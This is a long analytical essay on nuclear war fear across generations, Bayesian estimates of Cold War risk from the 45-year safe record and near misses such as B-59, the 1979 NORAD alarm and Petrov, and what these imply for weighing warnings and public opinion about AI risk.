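Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on high alert within days. In March and April, Riad, Drobov and colleagues surveyed 591 students at Czech universities for *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (2023). More than half were 22 or younger, so were born around 2000 or later. Even so, 46 percent of the students agreed that the chances of a nuclear war in their lifetime were very high, and 42 percent said the possibility often depressed them. In the previous four weeks,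 19 percent had looked for the nearest bomb shelter and 9 percent had stockpiled food, fuel or other essentials.

These students volunteered through social media and student organisations, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. The country is also close to Ukraine, where fighting had reached a nuclear power station. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about young people in general, but the survey shows that people with no memory of the Cold War can quickly come to fear nuclear war.

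American concern in 2025 was also high. YouGov found that 46 percent expected the United States to get into a nuclear war within ten years, nearly the same share as in 1982. The comparison is rough because Gallup interviewed a random sample by telephone in 1998, while YouGov surveyed members of an online panel, and more people gave neither answer in 2025. In 2025, 65 percent were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war themselves, compared with 69 percent in March 2022.

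By 2025, millions of American adults had been born after the Soviet Union dissolved. If Americans' expectation of nuclear war had depended mainly on memories of the Cold War, it should have kept falling as these adults replaced older people. Instead it returned to roughly its 1982 level, and current events explain that better than memories do.

The same YouGov poll found one clear difference by age. Forty-two percent of people aged 45 and over had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack, compared with 31 percent of younger adults. Memories of drills or of the 1980s may be one reason, but older people have also had more years to consider it. The older group also includes both people who ducked under desks in 1952 and people who were 11 when the Cold War ended. Americans' answers also differed by party, with 57 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expecting a nuclear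 war.

Expectations of a wider war have also risen recently, far too quickly for a change of generations to explain. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reports a POLITICO poll from February 2026 in which American, Canadian, British and French respondents, but not German ones, considered a world war within five years more likely than not. The share expecting one had risen sharply since March 2025.

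Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans for *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*. They found that most did not think about the risk, and that older people considered a nuclear detonation in their lifetime less likely than younger people did. Older people may have learned from the Cold War that such dangers pass, or they may have expected to live for fewer years, so questions about a person's lifetime need particular care.

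Age differences in views of deterrence have continued since the invasion. El Baz and Kafura's *Generational Attitudes in a New Nuclear Age* reports how many Americans thought nuclear weapons had been at least somewhat effective in preventing conflict between the United States and other countries. The table uses the usual birth years for each group.

| Generation | Born | Effective (%) |
|---|---|---|
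| Baby boomers | 1946–64 | 68 |
| Generation X | 1965–80 | 64 |
| Millennials | 1981–96 | 52 |
| Generation Z | From 1997 | 63 |

El Baz and Kafura suggest that younger people have less confidence in nuclear weapons because they grew up when the weapons were less prominent. The figures only partly support this explanation. Generation Z has no experience of the Cold War, but its answers were almost the same as those of Generation X, whose older members were teenagers in the early 1980s.

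### What people born later learned

Families seem to have passed on little about nuclear weapons directly. Most families in the research Fiske reviewed said they did not discuss nuclear issues. One study found that college students' views resembled what they thought their parents believed, but not what their parents actually believed. Living through the Cold War does not seem to have left older people feeling much better informed. In El Baz and Kafura's survey, 56 percent of baby boomers and 61 percent of Generation Z said they did not know enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether the weapons benefited or harmed them.

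Schools and films probably did more. Young people were among those most likely to say they had learned a lot from *The Day After*, according to Fiske. Documentaries that made fun of the drills probably also shaped how later generations pictured the 1950s. Someone born in 1975 may picture Bert the Turtle vividly without knowing anyone who remembers him.

Events that people learned about second-hand can become important to them again. Schuman and Rodgers found that more Americans named the Great Depression in 2000 than in 1985, although fewer of them had lived through it. The increase appeared in most of the cohorts born after the 1930s, and they suspect that a fall in share prices that spring had reminded people of the Depression. The war in Ukraine may likewise have revived what younger people had learned about the Cold War, but no survey has traced their fear to a particular lesson, film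 or relative.

The scattered studies that Kause and colleagues reviewed are poorly suited to finding such links. In an article from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), the team calls for researchers to retest established findings before applying them to people today. To identify a nuclear generation, researchers would need to ask people of the same age the same questions in several decades, and follow some of them as they grew older. They would also need to interview the children to learn what parents passed on.

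## What 45 years without nuclear war say about the risk

No nuclear war happened between 1946 and 1990, but the fear of one may still have been reasonable, since even a disaster with a one-in-three chance of happening usually does not happen. Judging whether the fear was out of proportion requires some idea of how large the danger was, and the years without nuclear war are only part of the evidence.

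### What a safe record can show

If the chance of a nuclear war is p every year, the chance of getting through one year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through 45 in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁵.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 45 safe years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 percent a year, the world would have had only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding one for 45 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance would have been about 40 percent, so avoiding war would not have been surprising.

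Laplace's rule estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened. After n years with s wars, it puts the chance of war in the next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which for 45 years without a nuclear war is 1/47, or about 2.1 percent. The rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before any evidence came in. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) uses a different standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 percent. For the same 45 years, this prior gives 0.5/46, or about 1.1 percent, roughly half the Laplace estimate.

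Bayes's theorem shows how the estimated risk depends on the starting assumption. Someone in 1945 might consider yearly risks of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent equally likely. After 45 years without nuclear war, this person would multiply the probability assigned to each figure by the chance of 45 safe years if that figure were correct, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

| Yearly chance of war | Weight before | Chance of 45 safe years | Weight after |
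|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 96% | 57% |
| 1% | 33% | 64% | 38% |
| 5% | 33% | 10% | 6% |

The average yearly risk falls from 2.0 to 0.7 percent, mostly because the 5 percent possibility loses more than four-fifths of its weight. The record is therefore strong evidence against high risks, but it barely helps to distinguish between low ones. Forty-five years without nuclear war are only one and a half times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, and almost equally likely at 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. Over a century, however, a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear war, and 0.1 percent to a 10 percent chance.

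The risk varied over time. Martin Hellman, a Stanford University engineer who has spent years trying to estimate it, suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. A safe record limits how high the total risk can have been, but it does not show when the risk was greatest.

### Selection effects

If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, historians could only ever find a record without one, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1 or 5 percent. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when only some outcomes leave observers or records behind. In this extreme case, the safe record would be no evidence about the risk, and the three weights in the example would stay at one-third each.

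One objection is that most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Lundgren assumes 300 million deaths for a war that does not severely affect the climate. For a war that causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail, Lundgren assumes about 3 billion deaths, or in one case the death of 80 percent of humanity. Even then, hundreds of millions of people would know that a war had taken place. Forecasters also distinguish between a catastrophe and human extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about each separately in a 2022 tournament.

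We can roughly estimate the size of a partial selection effect by treating ourselves as people picked at random from everyone who would be alive after 45 years, whether or not there had been a war. If a war would kill 80 percent of humanity, the weights in the example become 44, 40 and 16 percent, and the average yearly risk falls only to 1.2 percent. If it would kill 300 million people, the average is 0.7 percent, as before. Not everyone accepts this way of reasoning, but even with it the effect is large only for wars that kill most people.

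### Whether the public's estimate was too high

People in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, on average. Spread evenly over 45 years, that is a yearly risk of about 0.9 percent, which leaves about a two-thirds chance of no nuclear war in the whole period (0.991⁴⁵ ≈ 2/3). Nothing in the record shows that their estimate was too high.

The Americans who told Gallup at the end of 1983 that there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years were implying a much higher risk, of at least 6.7 percent a year. If the risk had been that high throughout the Cold War, the chance of 45 years without such a war would have been about 4 percent. But they were estimating the risk after a very tense autumn, not the average for the whole period, and one decade without a war is weak evidence that they were wrong.

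### Three near misses

A near miss, an event that could have led to nuclear war but did not, can add information that a count of safe years lacks. Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin. If the coin sometimes teeters on its edge before landing on the safe side, the danger is probably greater than if it always falls flat at once. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and the fuel caught fire. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Someone who had studied these failures could have seen the danger while the safety record was still perfect.

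The best-known near miss of the Cuban crisis took place on the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962. It carried one nuclear torpedo, but the crews of the American ships hunting it did not know that. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University, B-59 surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. Aircraft flew low overhead, fired past the submarine and dazzled the captain, Valentin Savitsky, with searchlights.

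What happened next is uncertain. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. By Ketov's account, Savitsky could not get below at once because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. But Vadim Orlov, a member of the crew, told the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi that Savitsky's outburst came before the submarine surfaced, and that Savitsky gave up the idea of using the torpedo after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer (Mozgovoi, 2002, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*).

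Neither Ketov nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he did not describe his own part or say that anyone had ordered the use of the torpedo. He said only that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived instinctively and believed himself at war. Hellman suggests there was about a 25 percent chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. His estimate is a guess based on disputed testimony, and even a nuclear attack on an American ship might not have led to a full-scale war.

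The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is better documented. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Lundgren cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that test data simulating a large attack had somehow got onto the live warning display during software development. The data also went to the Pentagon and the command in charge of American bombers and missiles.

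On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down the South Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he had no firm evidence. He later explained that the system was new and that the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles. He also described having "a funny feeling in my gut". Investigators concluded that sunlight had set off the satellite's sensors.

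### Luck or working safeguards

People disagree about whether the world was lucky in these events or the safeguards worked. After the 1979 alarm, a memorandum to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, described public concern as understandable among people unfamiliar with the system's safeguards. Faulty computer chips caused more false alarms in 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the situation was very serious and that another false alert was possible. But he expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

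The number of false alarms supports Brown's confidence to some extent. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes three levels of response at NORAD. At the first sign of attack, operators held a conference to check it. If another kind of sensor seemed to confirm the attack, they called a conference to assess the threat, and they brought in the president only if they were highly confident of an attack. Between 1977 and 1983 there were about 1,000 conferences at the lowest level and six at the middle level. No American alarm is known to have reached the president in this way.

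But most of those alarms came when nobody expected an attack. Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who said that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the other side's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already suggest that an attack was coming, so a false warning from one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. A thousand alarms resolved in calmer periods therefore show little about how operators would have handled one in October 1962.

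The Petrov case is harder to classify. The safeguard worked if his job was to judge whether a warning made sense, but if his orders were to pass the warning on, the system failed and his willingness to disobey saved it. Had he passed it on, his superiors might have rejected it for the same reasons he did. Lundgren considers these readings and treats the event as a real failure of the Soviet system. He estimates a 35 percent chance that an accident or false alarm would have started a nuclear war during the Cold War, which falls to 15 percent without the Petrov incident.

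The list of near misses is also incomplete. The submarine commanders kept the B-59 story quiet for decades, and other incidents may still be secret. Writers are more likely to retell an alarm that came close to disaster than one a technician dismissed in a minute, so the familiar stories probably make the warning systems look worse than they usually were.

### What analysts have estimated

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, estimates a risk of about 1 percent a year, within a range of 0.3 to 3 percent, after ruling out 10 percent and 0.1 percent. He rejects 10 percent based on the historical record, because the chance of surviving 60 years would have been less than one in 500. He relies on intuition to reject 0.1 percent, which would mean the world could expect to continue with its present policies for about 1,000 years before a full-scale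 war. That seems too optimistic to him and to most of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked. His earlier analysis of just one route to war produced a range of 0.02 to 0.5 percent.

Barrett and colleagues estimate only the risk of inadvertent war, in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack and fires what it thinks is a counterattack. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster. For example, a false alarm has to occur, officials have to pass it up to the leader, and the leader has to order a launch. The model multiplies the frequency of false alarms by the chances of the later steps. The median estimate for the United States and Russia is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

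The model's weakest point is the decision to launch, which no leader has ever made in response to a false alarm. For steps that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues assume, as Laplace's rule does, that every probability is equally likely. This can produce high estimates from very little evidence. After six serious alarms that went no further, for instance, the rule gives a one-in-eight chance that the next one will go further. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their figures are probably too high, but say that leaving out other routes to war could make the overall result too low.

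Lundgren covers three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war that escalates. He starts his estimate for the Cuban missile crisis from what the participants believed. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Lundgren takes a midpoint of 21 percent, then lowers it to 11.5 percent because the crisis ended without a major attack. If Kennedy was right, the crisis alone carried at least as much risk as 45 years at 0.9 percent a year.

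Lundgren estimates that the crises and false alarms that occurred during the Cold War carried a combined 44 percent chance of nuclear war. Including crises and conventional wars that could have occurred raises the estimate to 61 percent. These figures describe how often nuclear war would happen if the period could be repeated many times with the same dangers. They depend heavily on his assumptions, and halving or doubling the main ones changes the 44 percent to anything from 7 to 91 percent.

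Surveys of experts generally give lower figures, but they ask about the future. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent, only twice the experts' figure. In another project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict: Forecasting Nuclear Risk in 2022*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war that year at 0.35 percent and judged the yearly risk in the Cold War to have been similar.

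The table converts these estimates to yearly risks. It also includes a 1997 survey of 11 nuclear experts that Williams and colleagues report.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.9% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 1.3% or 2.1% |
| Experts in 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 0.7% |
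| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.05% |

Several of the estimates are close to 1 percent, but they do not independently confirm one another. They cover different events and periods, and Barrett and colleagues take the likely frequency of crises from Hellman's earlier work. Good forecasters can also disagree widely. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

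The Doomsday Clock records its editors' opinion rather than a probability, so it cannot show whether people were too afraid. Forty-five years without nuclear war count against an estimate of 5 percent a year, but no number of safe years can count against a setting of two minutes to midnight, because the editors have never defined how much more likely a catastrophe is at two minutes than at four, or over what period. The clock is also slow to respond to crises and stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban crisis.

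### Whether major war was unlikely anyway

The political scientist John Mueller thinks that many of these estimates start from a mistaken picture of the superpowers. In 1988, Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that they would probably have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. He gave four reasons:

- Their leaders remembered the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people.
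- Both countries had come out of it dominant in their own regions and had little to gain from another.
- Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct attack on major powers.
- Both sides believed that a small conflict could easily grow into an intolerable one, and the Korean War strengthened that belief.

Mueller adds that Stalin had seen what American industry could do. The United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks during the war, and an attack on Western Europe would have started another long war, with that industry on the other side. Mueller answers the argument that nuclear weapons made war uniquely frightening with an analogy: a jump from the 50th floor is probably more terrifying than one from the 5th, but anyone reasonably satisfied with life will avoid both.

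Lundgren calculates that between 1855 and 1945 the chance of a war involving most of the great powers breaking out was about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, there would be a 32 percent chance of 45 years without one even if nothing had changed. The absence of such a war during the Cold War is therefore weak evidence either that nuclear deterrence worked or that major war had become obsolete. Lundgren's estimate of the share of such wars that nuclear weapons prevented has a 95 percent range from 0.5 to 99.94 percent.

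Mueller's argument is strongest against the fear of a deliberate attack. It applies less well to false alarms and accidents, which can start a war nobody wants. Even a leader who wants peace might launch missiles if he believes the enemy's are already on their way. Still, if neither side wanted war, officers and leaders had good reason to doubt a warning. Petrov doubted his partly because the attack it showed made no sense. Mueller's view therefore implies a lower risk of war by mistake too, though it can't be used to calculate how much lower.

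The danger of nuclear war could have been very serious without the world needing extraordinary luck to get through the Cold War. At a risk of 1 percent a year, its chance of doing so would have been nearly two in three. Mueller leaves out this possibility in a later essay, the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, when he writes that either we are the luckiest people in history or others have overstated the risks. He does have good examples of overstatement. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years.

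### When fear prevents what people feared

When people avert a danger because they fear it, it looks like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose the risk of nuclear war would have been 3 percent a year without precautions, but frightened leaders reduced it to 0.5 percent. The chance of 45 years without nuclear war would have risen from 25 to 80 percent. Someone looking back could correctly conclude that the risk had been low, yet be wrong to think the fear had been unnecessary. Years without nuclear war are evidence, at most, of the risk that remained after people had responded to the danger.

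The Cuban crisis is the best evidence that fear made a difference. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on the missile sites, followed by an invasion. After several days of private discussion, Kennedy and some of his advisers recognised how dangerous an attack would be, and he chose a blockade. They did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later said the troops would almost certainly have used them. Mueller could answer that fear of another conventional world war would have made Kennedy just as cautious. But even he accepts that awareness of the danger eventually led to safer practices with nuclear weapons.

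Fear of a surprise attack put both sides under pressure to launch their missiles quickly, so fear did not always make the world safer. Lundgren estimates that, over a 44-year Cold War, accidents and false alarms would have had an 18 percent chance of causing a nuclear war without this pressure and a 71 percent chance if the pressure had lasted throughout. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* also points out that deterrence works only because there is some risk of nuclear war, so reducing that risk could weaken deterrence.

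The claim that warnings of nuclear war prevented it is convincing only if there is evidence that fear changed a particular decision and that the decision made war less likely. Without that evidence, anyone whose prediction of disaster fails could say the same. Kennedy's choice of a blockade probably meets this standard, but the drills and shelters do not, since they could only have reduced deaths after a war had begun.

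## What the nuclear decades say about judging newer risks

People who argue about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the Cold War in support of three arguments, but the nuclear record supports only a weaker version of each. Sceptics discount new warnings because the predicted nuclear war never came. People who take the warnings seriously reply that the public got used to living with the bomb, so calm is not evidence of safety. Campaigners add that worry changes little unless people see something useful to do.

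### Whether past false alarms justify a discount

The political scientist who argued in 1988 that the superpowers would probably have avoided a world war anyway now applies the same scepticism to AI. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists earlier predictions of disaster:

- After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.
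- Shortly after the Second World War, H. G. Wells announced that the end of all life was near and unavoidable.
- The American diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world".
- The historian Arnold Toynbee thought Western wars were growing more intense and had not yet reached their climax.
- In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world "moving ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent.
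- In 1982 the bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* said that people would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons.

These predictions failed in different ways. Another great war did come after 1918, although armies hardly used the chemical weapons people had feared so much. Grew and Morgenthau were badly wrong because they presented war as certain, but the years without one are much weaker evidence against people who gave it a modest probability.

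Mueller mainly disputes the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. A senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies had publicly put the odds above 10 percent, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year, close to several estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war.

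Mueller complains that if people are still here in ten years, the alarmists can claim to have been "90 percent right". One safe decade would hardly test their claim. Someone who now thinks the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent would afterwards give the higher figure a 48 percent chance of being correct and the lower figure 52 percent. A safe decade would hardly test the sceptics' view either, since a world with a 10 percent risk would get through it nine times out of ten.

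A history of false alarms does make each new warning weaker evidence. By Bayes's theorem,

odds of disaster after a warning = odds before it × (how often people warn of real dangers ÷ how often they warn of harmless things)

Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance before anyone warns of it, and people warn of 90 percent of real dangers. If they also warn of 10 percent of harmless things, a warning raises the chance to 16 percent. If they warn of 60 percent of harmless things, it raises the chance only to 3 percent. Frequent false alarms can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but a warning lowers the chance below the original 2 percent only if people warn of a larger share of harmless things than of real dangers.

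Some sceptics also take the starting figure from past alarms, so it depends heavily on which alarms they count. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. It cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers who thought in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people. The population is now eight billion. It also cites a 2019 warning about the next pandemic, but Covid-19 broke out that year and killed millions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts global warming on a similar list, although the warming is continuing.

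Long lists can also count the same danger several times. Grew, Morgenthau and *The Fate of the Earth* all warned of war between the superpowers, so their failures amount to little more than one test. If ten independent alarms had all proved false, Laplace's rule would still give the next one a one-in-twelve chance of being right, or about 8 percent, which is not far below the figure Mueller finds extravagant. After a hundred false alarms, the chance would be about 1 percent. The rule is crude, but a short list of failures cannot justify near-certainty that the next warning is false. The selection effect makes such a list even weaker evidence against warnings of human extinction.

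Other warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover. Mueller partly accepts this argument, endorsing a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If so, a warning is not necessarily a false alarm just because the disaster never happened, since people seldom restrain something that nobody has called dangerous. The argument still needs evidence in each case. Scientists could measure the chemicals and the ozone, but for nuclear war the best example is a single decision, Kennedy's choice of a blockade over air strikes.

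Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises catastrophe scenarios, which often accompany warnings. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI disaster. The companies expected it within 6 to 12 months and thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Lawson traces the phrase to the 1983 television film of the same name and to the research institute RAND, which turned it into a planning method in the early 1990s. A 1996 RAND study imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson notes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

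Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile, but he objects that these scenarios treat disaster as inevitable, assume the public will panic, and help companies get what they want from Congress. News outlets then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. This is a good reason not to count a scenario as evidence, and the research on disasters supports his doubts about panic. But a company's interest in a warning does not make the warning false. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had an interest in saying little about fallout, which was a real danger. Lawson's argument is also about cyberattacks, which happen often enough for people to learn from them, so it applies poorly to a disaster without precedent. The companies' forecast at least has a deadline, so anyone can check it in October 2027.

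### Whether public calm is evidence of anything

Interest in nuclear weapons fell after 1963 while the superpowers kept building them, and it is low again today. An expert interviewed in an article on Bunk, a history website, says interest is lower than in the 1980s because "we've normalized nuclear competition". People can also tire of repeated warnings. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026), a reporter who has followed the clock for a decade describes feeling "numb and cynical" about it.

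Such remarks show that attention has faded, but they do not explain why. Paul Slovic's research on numbing does not explain the decline either, because it concerns the number of victims rather than the passing of time.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, warn that existing AI systems could amplify decision-makers' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation in a crisis. If they are right, the danger depends on what a few people do in a few hours, and we can learn little about it from the public's mood beforehand.

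Public calm is evidence of safety only if people are calm more often when the danger is low than when it is high. This was partly true during the Cold War. Expectations of war rose during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and were much lower six months after the Cuban crisis. But people could respond only to what they knew, and several near misses stayed secret. Calm is therefore weak evidence of safety, and only for dangers the public knows about.

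Public calm is not evidence of danger either, since the public may be right to be calm. Robert Coles disliked his colleagues' habit of treating calm as a symptom.

Many people worry about AI, but their concern is not a reliable guide to the danger. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If Americans were just getting used to AI, concern should have fallen in both groups. The danger is the same for both, so at least one group's trend must partly reflect something other than the danger, perhaps what the politicians and commentators they trust say about AI.

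### Concern about AI and what people do about it

The share of Americans who say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival is about the same as the share who supported a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned in September 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) divides this into 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The question asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent could reasonably have said yes.

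Roser also compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI, all based on random samples. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. The positive share varied almost fourfold with the wording, but in all five surveys more people were negative than positive.

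In October 2025, 53 percent of respondents to a Yahoo News/YouGov poll said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, SmarterArticles reports. A year later, 64 percent in another poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

These are all closed questions, which tend to elicit more worry than open ones, as the Illinois interviews during the Cuban crisis showed. There is less evidence about how prominent AI is among people's concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites Seismic Foundation research in which people ranked AI low among public issues. That research predates the 2026 polls, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that AI may rank higher now, at least among Democrats. In that poll, 53 percent of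 Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

Meanwhile, the share of Americans who use chatbots at least occasionally rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to Pew figures reported in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026). In the Yahoo survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily users also tended to be more afraid for the future.

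People can use a chatbot and still be sincerely concerned about AI. A person who gives up chatbots loses something useful and makes almost no difference to the risk. Susan Fiske explained inaction on nuclear war in much the same way. Better measures of behaviour would be how many people have written to a politician, given money or changed their vote because of AI.

Some actions on AI do have public support. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Like the nuclear freeze, these are simple demands that people can support without technical knowledge. But the freeze had wide support and still never became policy. People can also favour a safety standard without sharing the belief that action can work, which helped to set antinuclear activists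 apart.

The claim that concern needs an action people believe in therefore fits protest and household preparations well, but government policy less well, because a law can stay in effect after people stop worrying, as the Swiss shelter law did.

### A survey before and after a talk on AI

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken at Harvard University before and after an event on 11 March 2026, to test how it changed people's views of the risk from AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

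The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability bands. The median answer rose from the band around 50 percent to the one around 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change, because a median can jump a whole band when a few people change their answers. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys gave the same answer each time.

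The table shows how the change varied with how much people had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier knowledge | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

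Newcomers may have moved most because they learned most, or because they knew fewer objections. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the 180 or so attendees answered both surveys. They were unusually worried from the start. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the condition about unimpeded development, gave a median of 5 percent. Before the talk, 93 percent of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys.

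The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard someone argue for a view may also feel some pressure to agree. The survey did not ask what people intended to do, and both rounds took place the same evening. The extra attention that *The Day After* brought to nuclear war faded within weeks, so a third survey a month or two later would have been a better test of whether the talk had a lasting effect.

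### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

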